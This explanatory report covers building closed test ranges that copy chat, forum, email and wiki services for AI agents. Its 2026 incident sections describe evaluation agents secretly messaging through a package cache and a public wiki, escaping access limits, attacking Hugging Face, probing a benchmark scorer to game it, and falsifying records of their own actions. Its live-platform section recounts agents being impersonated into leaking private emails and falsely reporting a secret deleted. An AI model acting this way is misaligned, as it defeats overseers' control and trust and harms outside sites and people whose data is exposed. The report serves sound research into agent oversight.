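# Emulating messaging, social media and collaboration platforms inside closed test ranges

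## What a platform inside a closed range is for

A closed range is a test network with no route to the public internet, so its builders have to supply copies of whatever the people or programs inside need from the outside world, such as web pages, email or a chat service. Security trainers have long used similar networks, called cyber ranges. *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (2020) lists the US Department of Defense's National Cyber Range as the first publicly reported one. *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency NIST, defines a cyber range as a representation of an organisation's network and tools, joined to a simulated internet that replicates web pages, browsers and email as the customer needs them. The European Cyber Security Organisation's definition, quoted in the *Glossary* of the vendor CYBER RANGES, adds simulated users and third-party services. "Closed" is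 a stricter condition than either definition sets, since neither requires isolation and NIST even includes ranges that people can reach online from anywhere.

The inhabitants of interest here are AI agents, which are language models that act in a loop through tools such as a shell, a browser or a messaging account. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) uses a compact version of this loop. At each step, a program sends the model its instructions and a record of the model's own earlier steps. The model returns one operation, such as reading an entry or submitting an answer, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the record. The agent stops when it submits an answer or reaches 20 steps. The record never includes another agent's steps, so two agents can influence each other only through something outside both loops.

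A channel is anything one agent can change and another can observe, whether or not anyone built it for communication. A chat room is a channel, and so is a file name in a shared folder or, as OpenAI's evaluation agents found in July 2026, a cache of software packages. Channels with the same rules for who may write, who may read, how readers find content and how long it lasts form a channel class. A study's coordination substrate is the particular service or store through which its agents can exchange information.

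*The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) reconstructs how evaluation agents wrote into a third party's public wiki between May and July 2026. Lütje worked only from outside traces, without the operator's prompts, logs or correct answers. A closed range keeps such effects off other people's systems and gives the researcher the records Lütje lacked.

### Emulation, simulation and mocks

When an agent tries to post "my half is 34" in a team chat room, the result depends on how the builders copied the chat service.

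In an emulation, real or functionally equivalent chat-server software runs inside the range, typically in a container (an isolated bundle of a program and the files it needs). The server checks the account and its membership in the room, stamps the message with a time and an identifier, forwards it to every connected member, and keeps or discards a copy according to its settings. Another agent in the room can read the number. If the software has the features, an agent can also do things nobody planned for, such as putting the number in the room's topic line or in its own display name.

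A simulation replaces the server with a model of it. A statistical model of posting might take a room's size and the hour of the day and return the expected number of messages, or the chance that a post gets a reply. It can cover a million rooms with little computation, but agents cannot enter these rooms, and there is no text to read unless the modeller adds some.

A mock is smaller still. It is a function that accepts the agent's call and returns "message sent" without creating a message. To the agent, this can look the same as a call to the emulated server. A mock is enough to test whether an agent picks the right recipient, but not whether two agents coordinate. The agents can't receive each other's messages through it, so a finding of no coordination would reflect the mock rather than the agents.

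The literature uses these terms more loosely. *The Dos and Don'ts of Industrial Network Simulation* (2019) distinguishes mimicking a system's states (simulation) from reproducing its behaviour (emulation), but notes that people often use the words interchangeably and uses "simulation" for both. Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) draw a sharper distinction in *COHORT*, where they test network defences on an emulator that boots real firewall, switch and router firmware. They point out that attack and defence in a simulator are state transitions in a program, so it cannot show the side effects of a real configuration change. The main drawback of emulation is that it is harder to scale. *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* reports an earlier survey's finding that software-only simulations scale easily, whereas researchers can more readily validate the performance of an emulation.

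The distinction between mocks and emulated platforms is also blurry. A mock that stores what it receives and returns it to other callers is a small emulation of one feature. The store in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment offered little more than that (listing, reading and writing keys), and some agents used it to exchange results.

Range designers sometimes grade fidelity by technique. *Towards Automated Cyber Range Design* (2023) rates simulation as low fidelity, a mixture of simulation and emulation as medium, and emulation as high. This is reasonable for a firewall, where most of the behaviour under study comes from the software and its configuration. But a forum's behaviour comes partly from the people in it, so a perfect installation of real forum software with no posts, members or moderators would earn the top grade without resembling any forum people use. Builders try to fill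 the gap with seeded content (posts, files, accounts and histories loaded before a run) and simulated users (scripted or model-driven accounts that post and reply). Fidelity should therefore be defined more narrowly, as the degree to which a copy leads to the same behaviour as the original on a stated feature, since the same copy can be faithful for editing but very poor for search.

### Chat, forum, email list, shared document

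*Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) compares seven media, from face-to-face talk to letters, by what they permit. The properties it uses include cotemporality (the message arrives roughly as the sender produces it), reviewability (the receiver can go back to it) and revisability (the sender can polish it privately before sending). It classes email as reviewable and revisable but not cotemporal. For agents that share a service, changes after posting matter more than private revision, because a later reader may see something different from what an earlier reader saw.

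The table shows the usual arrangement in each family. Operators can alter nearly every cell.

| Family | Who can write | Who can read | Pushed or looked for | Editable after posting | How long it lasts | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat room | Members of the room | Members present; later arrivals only if the server keeps history and shows it to them | Pushed to connected members; older messages on request | Common in team chat products, absent from basic IRC | Anywhere from the moment of delivery to indefinitely, by server setting | Author or room operator, where the software allows it |
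| Forum | Registered accounts, sometimes anyone | Often anyone, with or without an account | Looked for through listings, search and links; optional notices to followers | Usually, by the author and moderators | Until someone deletes it | Author within limits; moderators and administrators |
| Email list | Subscribers; on open lists, anyone with the address | Subscribers; anyone, if there is a public archive | Pushed to inboxes; the archive looked for | No; a correction is a new message | As long as any inbox or archive keeps a copy | Administrators, from the archive only; each recipient, from their own inbox |
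| Shared document or wiki | Anyone with edit rights; on an open wiki, anyone | Anyone with access or, under some settings, the link | Looked for; optional notices of changes | Yes, including text by other people | Current text until the next edit; older versions in the revision history | Any editor, from the current text; usually only administrators, from the history |

The handling of past messages varies most among chat platforms. On IRC, an open text-chat protocol, the server operator chooses how to store them. *Channel history*, in the manual for the IRC server UnrealIRCd, lists three options: no history, history in memory, which a restart erases, and history on disk. Restarting a range's servers between runs may therefore erase one room's messages but carry another's into the next run. Limits on the number and age of stored lines also apply. Matrix, a newer chat protocol, has *history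 visibility* rules that control who can read a room's past messages. Each room has one of four settings. The default, "shared", lets anyone who joins read what members sent before, and the most open setting lets people who have never joined read the messages.

Deleting a chat message also does not necessarily remove every copy. An extension listed in IRCv3's *Working Group Updates* (2024) can remove a message from the stored history or request that other people's chat programs hide it, but an agent that has already copied the text into its own record keeps that copy either way.

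A forum thread has its own address and stays there whether or not anyone is online. On many forums, a reply moves an old thread back to the top of the listing, where it is easier to find. Moderation can make posts harder to find, as when a forum holds a new account's first posts until a moderator approves them. A copy of that forum without moderators will not match the original, because those posts will either never appear or appear unscreened.

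An email-list message is copied to each subscriber's inbox and often to an archive. Only people who had subscribed when it was sent receive the inbox copies, but an archive can make the message available to anyone. For example, a public archive run by a third party holds a forwarded message with an abstract by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen. To write to a list, the sender must first have the right address, and delivery does not guarantee that anyone will read the message soon, as Clark and Brennan observe of email generally.

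In a shared document, one writer can overwrite another's words. A wiki usually keeps the old text, so Lütje could work from 14,591 saved revisions with their full text. A revision history records only writing, though. Evidence of which pages the agents had requested came from a separate request log, and a range that keeps only its documents' histories would lack that evidence.

### Two halves of one answer

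These properties can determine whether agents can coordinate at all, as a task from Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment shows. One agent receives the number 861298 and adds its digits to get 34. Its partner does the same with 659838 and gets 39. Both must answer with the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither has the other's number. In the experiment, the agents ran at the same time. Suppose instead that one runs in the morning and stops, and the other starts in the afternoon.

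A chat room without history does not work for agents that connect at different times. The morning agent joins and posts 34, but no other member is connected, so the server forwards the message to no one and does not store it. The afternoon agent joins an empty room and cannot finish its task without the number.

A forum lets the two agents combine their numbers even though they run at different times. The morning agent opens a thread and posts 34. Hours later the afternoon agent finds the thread in the forum's listing, multiplies 34 by its own number, 39, and submits 1,326. It can also post 39, but this helps the morning agent only if something starts that agent again. Some real deployments restart agents routinely. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes software-writing agents that run as scheduled jobs and whose only memory between runs is a shared board of issues, which they read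 again on each run.

A chat room can work if its history is switched on. On an IRC server that keeps history in memory, the afternoon agent would find the 34 unless the server had restarted at noon or enough later messages had pushed the 34 past the line limit. The agent would also find it in a Matrix room on default settings. A description of an experiment is therefore incomplete if it says only that "the agents had access to chat".

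Eugster, Felber and colleagues, in *The Many Faces of Publish/Subscribe*, call two parties decoupled in time if they do not need to be active at the same time, and decoupled in space if they do not need to know each other. Direct message passing provides neither kind of decoupling, while a shared space, where some programs put data and others take it, provides both but requires readers to check for new data. The forum works like such a space. Having to check is a problem for agents, because one that checks before its partner has written must check again. Abrahamsson and colleagues found that whether their most capable model coordinated depended largely on this second check.

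### Stigmergy

The afternoon agent found a number and used it without needing to know that the morning agent existed. Biologists call this stigmergy, which means coordination through traces left in a shared medium rather than through messages addressed to someone. Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, traces the idea to the entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who used it in 1959 to explain how termites repair a nest. The termites at first drop mud more or less at random. A deposit stimulates others to add mud in the same place, and the heaps grow into columns and arches without the termites following a plan or communicating directly.

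*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) sets out Heylighen's four parts of stigmergy: an agent, a medium, a trace and a stimulation rule that links traces to later actions. In the forum example, the medium is the forum and the trace is the post. The stimulation rule is the hardest part for a range builder to inspect, because it lies in the agent's instructions and in whatever the model learned in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as places where stigmergy occurs among language-model agents. Heylighen's popular essay *Stigmergy* gives Wikipedia and Google Docs as examples for humans.

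Abrahamsson and colleagues define a minimal stigmergic event broadly, as any read of an entry that another agent wrote. Such a read can pass information between agents without coordinating their work. In one case from their logs, two agents with unrelated sequence problems both saved a result under the name "eighth_term". One of them read back 77, which was the other's answer, noted that it was incorrect and submitted its own answer, 52.

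The same service can carry both messages and traces. An email to a list is a message to its subscribers, but it is a trace to a stranger who finds it in the archive a year later. The stranger relies on public discoverability, the chance that an agent with no invitation or address finds a page, group or message through search, links or listings. Permission to read is not enough, since a Matrix room open to the world may still go unnoticed if no listing or link points to it. IRCv3's *chathistory Extension* describes a command for listing conversations, but the command returns only channels in which the user already has visible history, along with the user's direct-message contacts.

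### What a range can get wrong

Closing the network removes some of the ways strangers find content. On the public web, a search engine may bring an outsider to a forum thread. Inside the range, this happens only if the builders run their own search engine, let it index the forum, and give it enough other pages for the thread to compete with. The value of such a range depends on two things, the first of which is how faithfully the copies reproduce search, public discovery and moderation. Running the original software provides only part of that fidelity.

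It also matters which channel classes the range lacks. If a range has excellent copies of all four service families but no package cache, agents that would have found each other through the cache may never use the chat rooms, and the researcher will record that they did not coordinate. To find such gaps, researchers need to list everything the agents can change and observe, which includes more than the applications people use to talk.

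## Incident reports: where agents in tests communicated in 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing set up message boards in two places not built for messaging: an internal store of software packages and a nearly abandoned German-language wiki. In both cases, the agents found the channel without anyone pointing them to it. Neither case was an experiment, so there was no comparison group, and nobody decided in advance what to record.

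### The first board in the package repository

Agents that write software often need packages, which are ready-made pieces of code normally downloaded from public registries. OpenAI hosted Artifactory, JFrog's package repository, inside its research environment so that its agents could get packages without contacting those registries directly. Many agents logged in to it with the same credentials.

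In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI traces the first board to a training run on 12 May. An agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents probing the repository found such notes and added their own, and the collection grew into a board. They did this without exploiting a vulnerability, because the credentials they had for installing packages also let them write where other agents could read.

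Some message boards grew out of notes that agents had not written for each other. When OpenAI later reviewed its training runs, it found cases in which agents had written notes into shared infrastructure as a memory for themselves or to test a system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that other agents were present, and started using the same place to collaborate. In these cases, stigmergy, or indirect coordination through traces left in a shared environment, came before messages addressed to other agents.

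The board operated for almost two months. By 26 May, agents had got around the limits on their internet access, partly with information from the board. An internal team noticed board activity around the same time. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI took it offline the next day and switched to a fresh instance on 6 July, which erased the old messages. It also withdrew the shared credentials from new workloads and restricted the requests agents could make. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July agents had a new board.

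The rebuild emptied the repository but did not change the models. According to OpenAI, the agents that started the new board ran on a model trained while the first board existed. OpenAI's reviewers found that agents in training had occasionally used improvised channels and that training had reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI believes the behaviour generalised from training in which agents used an official collaboration tool and were rewarded for working together. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Researchers who wipe every server between runs may therefore still be testing agents that have learned to look for each other.

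### The second board, from 8 July

The fullest account of the second board is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It is based on the messages themselves and on transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. Two of the three writers work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

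The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must attack a piece of software through one specified vulnerability. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. One agent, which later named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, concluded that the task was impossible. It had noticed that many other agents were using the same Artifactory instance. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it started the main board by creating a folder whose name was a request for ideas. From then on, agents wrote to each other mostly through folder names.

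Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so they could get it to pass tasks they couldn't solve.

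The growth was partly due to OpenAI launching more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. It also depended on the tasks. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, across many attempts. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. A board might therefore not form in a range that contains the same repository but gives its agents short, solvable tasks.

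PHASEONE10841 did not know that other agents had started a board elsewhere in Artifactory about five hours earlier that day. Its own board became far more popular, but the investigators do not establish why.

### How the agents divided the work

A list of folders in a package cache has no rooms and no way to address anyone, so the agents made up their own conventions. They began each message with "zz" because the tool they used to read the cache listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put messages at the top. They added a word for the type of message, such as a question or an answer, and the name of the intended reader. To send a file, they encoded it and split it over hundreds or thousands of entries. Of the roughly 1.2 million entries that began with "zz", over a million were pieces of 5,855 files.

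Mailboxes took longer to catch on. An agent created and announced the first clear mailbox on 9 July, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, created a folder for its own replies after having trouble with the number of entries at the top level of the board. Others eventually copied the idea, and Wijk and colleagues tagged 19,504 messages up to 13 July as using mailboxes.

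Much of the work passed through a few coordinators. One of them, which the report calls PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted the rest of its name, had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and let it take over. While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent around 10% of all assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed on parts of their work to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment from it, directly or through intermediaries.

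The agents also had rules for shared items. An item could have an "owner", and other agents could post HOLD, VETO or STOP to prevent a change. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, since only the owner was supposed to write the file. The teammate checked what the team had done before, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Other attempts went less well. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and another complained that someone had changed a shared repository despite its HOLD.

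Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically so readers could check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published keys by the end of that day, and they sent 429 signed messages. At least one reader seems to have acted on a signature without verifying it. Because the messages stayed in the cache, the convention outlasted most of the runs that produced it. Agents in a later group, after the period under investigation, rediscovered the board and began signing their messages too.

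### What the July findings rest on

OpenAI set the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation, which covered seven agreed questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report, so the account of the May note and the first board comes from OpenAI alone.

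The terms drew criticism. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who said that groups like METR depend on the companies they investigate for continued access. Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point. They took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they write that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

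OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Some missing details would still help someone building a range. The report gives the number of agents launched only as "tens of thousands" and omits the exact budgets, so readers cannot calculate what share of agents found the board or how long an agent typically ran before finding it.

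The main evidence is a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimate that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's location, and the analysis includes only agents that interacted with the board. The analysis can therefore show how agents used the board, but it can't explain why most of the others never found it or chose to ignore it.

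The three investigators could not read over a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, in six days on site, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. These analysis agents missed a large amount of data for one draft figure and made up differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and the investigators worry that this exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. The message totals, which come from counting entries, are therefore more reliable than the accounts of teamwork, which often come from a model's summary.

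Agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. A range that studies coordination should therefore keep its logs where the agents cannot change them, and record activity at the shared service as well as inside each agent's container.

### The DSE wiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. It describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSE wiki and the rest on several other sites. DSE wiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that people had edited about 20 times in the previous ten years. The posts appear to be from the same episode that Lütje reconstructed from saved revisions.

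The agents were answering timed questions with information from the web, usually five questions per task. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of over 43 minutes, and then only about a minute for a follow-up question it had not seen before. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent with 65 seconds to find a statistic could gain a lot from a page where another agent had left the answer. Agents that learned of a question in advance could use the break to prepare.

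The agents were meant to have read-only access to the web, but they got around this restriction. Their first successful write to DSE wiki was on 24 May, nearly two weeks after the earliest known attempt on another public wiki. For about three weeks they mostly posted lists of useful links. Activity jumped on 16 June, when they began to write to each other explicitly. In the next seven days they made around 13,000 edits, in which they asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. One agent stored parts of an education dataset in compressed form across several pages. The wiki's administrator was deleting pages during this time, and some agents responded by making backups. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July.

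On the Artifactory board, a first message led to a thousand more within three hours, while the other board, the wiki, held only links for three weeks before agents began conversing there. A researcher who ran a copy of the wiki for two days might have concluded that agents use it only for bookmarks.

The wiki researchers counted over 3,700 names that the agents gave themselves, but the number of agents may differ, since one agent could use several names and two agents could use the same one. Wijk and colleagues had the same doubt about names on the Artifactory board, and they resolved most of it by matching messages to transcripts. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for the wiki, or establish what an agent thought it was doing, because the agents' reasoning traces are not public. The wiki researchers don't know whether the task was part of training or an evaluation.

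### Who ran the wiki agents

The researchers attributed the agents to OpenAI from outside evidence. Many of the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", referred to the company, but this is weak evidence because anyone can type a name. About 98.5% of the roughly 17,000 edits on DSE wiki came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. A stronger clue is that requests for the same pages usually followed within minutes from addresses that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT's tool for fetching web pages.

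The later version of the report on collusion.wiki argues that the agents did not belong to an outside customer running OpenAI's models on Azure, though such a customer could have left much the same traces. Running so many agents for six weeks would be unusual and expensive for anyone but an AI company, and the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried. On 21 June, people also began to visit the agents' pages from addresses registered to OpenAI in San Francisco, and the agents stopped posting the next day. The researchers infer that employees found the board and shut the agents down, which fits the dates but is not proven by them.

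OpenAI has since accepted that the agents were its own. Its spokesperson told Reuters, which first reported the case, that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and did not belong in a report on that incident. On 5 September the company acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It now calls this the "wiki incident" and classes it as misalignment, meaning the models did not follow human intentions. Nolan points out that OpenAI did not say in its statement what it had known or when it had learned of the activity. The European Commission has confirmed that it received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but has not confirmed when.

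OpenAI later said it had stayed silent because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported (The Business Times, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*). On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six other cases. Two involve communication channels, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. In one, models used a software repository as a message board. ITPro does not name the repository, so it may be Artifactory again. In the other, agents working together shared files through a public file-hosting site, although their task required them to use only local files. OpenAI warns that such reports describe single instances and do not show how often the behaviour occurs.

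### Choosing channels for a range

A builder who starts from a list of messaging services will leave out both of these channels, and one who does include a wiki would probably copy a large, busy one. The table describes the two boards by properties that also distinguish ordinary messaging services.

| Property | Artifactory, second board | DSE wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Installing software | Shared notes for programmers |
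| Who could write | Agents with permission to install packages | Anyone; these agents were supposed only to read |
| Who could read | Agents using the same instance | Anyone on the web |
| Where a message was | Mostly in the name of a folder | In the text of a page |
| How long it lasted | Until OpenAI shut down the repositories on 20 July | Until someone deleted the page, with most of the text still in the edit history |

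A range for agents that write code will usually need a package repository, which its builder is likely to treat as infrastructure rather than as part of the study. But agents that share one writable instance can communicate through it. Giving each agent its own instance removes that channel, along with any chance of observing what happened at OpenAI. Either choice can be reasonable, but a study of coordination should state which one it used.

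A single service can also contain several channels. The agents in July used at least one other part of the Artifactory cache and the descriptive fields attached to cached items, and they sometimes exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimated for the investigators that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within Artifactory. A range that logged only folder names would have captured most of that communication but missed the board that came first that day.

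In both incidents, the agents were supposed to work alone and improvised with what they could reach, so the incidents do not show that agents prefer package caches to chat rooms. Agents that have an ordinary chat server might never look in the cache. Testing this would require a range with both, where only some groups of agents can use the chat server. Both incidents also come from one company, though Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised boards in incidents with other companies' agents. About 95% of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack ran on a single internal model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration.

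Incident reports also over-represent channels that keep records, since exchanges in a chat room without history would leave nothing to find. The wiki researchers found their case by searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity in late August, two months after most of the activity had ended. They could still find it because the wiki had saved the edits. The Artifactory messages were still in the cache when OpenAI copied it on 20 July.

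## Observation of agents on live platforms

In early 2026, researchers and operators also gave agents accounts on real messaging services and observed their behavior. Unlike the agents in the OpenAI incidents, these agents had permission to communicate. They also encountered people who were not part of the study.

### Six agents on Discord and ProtonMail

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging accounts, files and scheduled tasks. Each agent had its own virtual machine and a shell, and could rewrite its own instructions. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on Discord, a commercial chat service. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a second server.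 The agents also had ProtonMail email accounts, which took a lot of human help to set up.

Each agent had an owner with authority over it. Twenty AI researchers then tried to break the agents, often by approaching them as strangers. The paper describes eleven main cases and five more in which the attempt did not work as planned. It does not estimate how often the agents fail, and the researchers did not document every unsuccessful attempt.

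### How chat and email differed

The agents answered on Discord whenever someone addressed them. One of them, Ash, announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote, because it had no way to mute the chat. Email usually went unanswered until an agent checked its inbox. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist, but heartbeats and scheduled tasks often failed to run, so people sometimes told an agent over Discord to check its email. An agent's response time to email depended heavily on the scheduler, which a range builder could easily overlook when copying the mail server.

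Two agents can keep a conversation going for a long time because they answer chat so readily. When a researcher told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages, they continued for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and designed a coordination protocol without being asked. In another test, Flux mistook its own earlier messages in the channel for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare. It recognized the mistake after about six minutes.

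Discord accounts have a fixed user ID and a display name that the user can change. When a researcher took the display name of Ash's owner in a channel where the agent already distrusted them, Ash noticed that the ID did not match and refused to cooperate. The same trick worked in a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation, and the researcher got Ash to delete its memory and instruction files. A copy of Discord would need fixed user IDs to reproduce the first result and private channels to reproduce the second.

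A shared chat room let two agents, Doug and Mira, discuss a request that each had handled separately by email. A researcher had asked each of them to move a file; Doug refused and Mira did it. Their owner later reminded them to check their email, and both posted summaries of their recent activity in a joint Discord channel. Doug saw that Mira had received the same request and warned that it looked like social engineering, and the two agreed on a stricter policy. With email alone, they could have discussed the request only if one had thought to write to the other.

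The shared room gave the agents Doug and Mira less protection when both relied on the same evidence. Another researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents asked the Discord account whether it was genuine and accepted its answer. They were right that the email was false, but an impostor on Discord would have given the same answer.

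The agents' mailboxes also held private information. When someone who was not its owner pressured it, Ash handed over a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine that had nothing to do with that person. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number contained in an email but revealed it when asked for the whole email. A researcher also disabled one mail server with about ten emails, each with an attachment of roughly 10 MB.

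The agent Ash could not delete just the one email containing a secret, so, with the sender's approval, it wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner could still see the message on ProtonMail's website. During the same exchange, Ash promised to reply "silently via email only" while posting about the secret in a public Discord channel. Shapira and colleagues found that agents did not reliably keep track of who could see which channel. A range can test whether agents do this only if it has several channels with different audiences.

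One researcher also introduced a channel outside the original set-up by persuading Ash to keep a "constitution" for the Discord server in a GitHub text file that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules and a list of banned members. Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and, without being asked, passed the link to another agent. These actions depended on the file being editable after Ash had accepted it and on Ash's power to remove members, so a copy of Discord without administrator roles would have made Ash look safer.

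### Moltbook and its instruction file

Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit that opened to AI agents in late January 2026. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains how an OpenClaw agent takes part. Its owner installs an instruction file that tells the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat. The agent then regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, which may involve looking at the feed, commenting on a post or writing a new one.

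Three studies measured activity on the forum over different periods.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments collected | Accounts that wrote something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, *The Moltbook Illusion* | 27 January to 10 February | 226,938 | 447,043 of 3.86 million | 55,932 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | 120,852 |
| Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* | 28 January to 31 July | 3,251,763 | 17.7 million | 183,565 |

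The forum's own figures are much larger. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a homepage showing a count of over 2.8 million agents, so fewer than 7% of registered accounts could have written anything by the end of July. Registering an agent took a single request to the server, although a person was then supposed to verify it by email and a post on X.

Moltbook's checklist for agents seems to have shaped their behaviour more than the forum's features did. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instructions to identify six changes. Rate limits and content filters had immediate effects, but agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became a step in the checklist. Commenting was already a step, which may explain why agents wrote millions of comments but left 97.3% of them without upvotes. Copying Moltbook's software into a range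 without the checklist would probably produce a very different forum.

These are before-and-after comparisons on a platform where much else was changing. For example, Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute a peak in comments between 4 and 6 February to the instructions, but Li (2026) found that four accounts posted over 118,000 comments on 5 February, so the instructions may not have been the only cause.

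### How much the agents replied to each other

In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 59.6% of Moltbook posts received no comments. Among posts that did, the median time to the first comment was 55 seconds. In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own thread. The 85.6% figure may be somewhat high, because the forum's interface did not let the researchers collect every nested reply. They later collected complete threads for only 7,243 heavily discussed posts.

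Li and Zerhoudi et al. both measured reciprocity. A comment by agent A on a post by agent B creates a link from A to B, and the link is reciprocated if B has also commented on a post by A. Li found that 1.09% of links were reciprocated, and Zerhoudi et al. found 3.3%. Li had only 11.6% of the comments from the period, and a missing comment can make a reciprocated link look one-sided, so the difference does not show that agents became more sociable.

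Zerhoudi and colleagues contrast their 3.3% with 22% on Twitter, but the Twitter figure counts people who follow each other. Di Ciocco and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison by applying the same analysis to Moltbook and to Reddit in 2008, in the six months after users could first create their own communities. They looked at the patterns of comments among groups of three accounts. Patterns with an exchange in both directions were more common on Reddit. The only pattern more common on Moltbook was one account commenting on two others, with no interaction in return. Moltbook accounts also tended to be short-lived, and only about a quarter of those that wrote anything ever commented. Early Reddit's users were people, but they also belonged to a different period of the internet, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having agents as members.

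Agents that rarely reply to each other can still read each other's posts, and none of the three studies could observe reading. The low reciprocity on Moltbook is therefore little evidence for or against stigmergy, which doesn't require replies.

The studies give some evidence of how agents found each other. Li estimates that 85.9% of first contacts between two agents came through new posts in the feed, against 0.8% through mentions. Li could not see what the agents had been looking at, and inferred this from how few upvotes a post had when the comment arrived. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that community names on Moltbook matched the posts less well than on early Reddit, and that the match got worse over time. An agent looking for a topic by community name would often have ended up in the wrong place.

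### Who was writing

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. Li disputes this. In the forum's first days, security researchers found that its database was open, that people could post as any agent, and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents.

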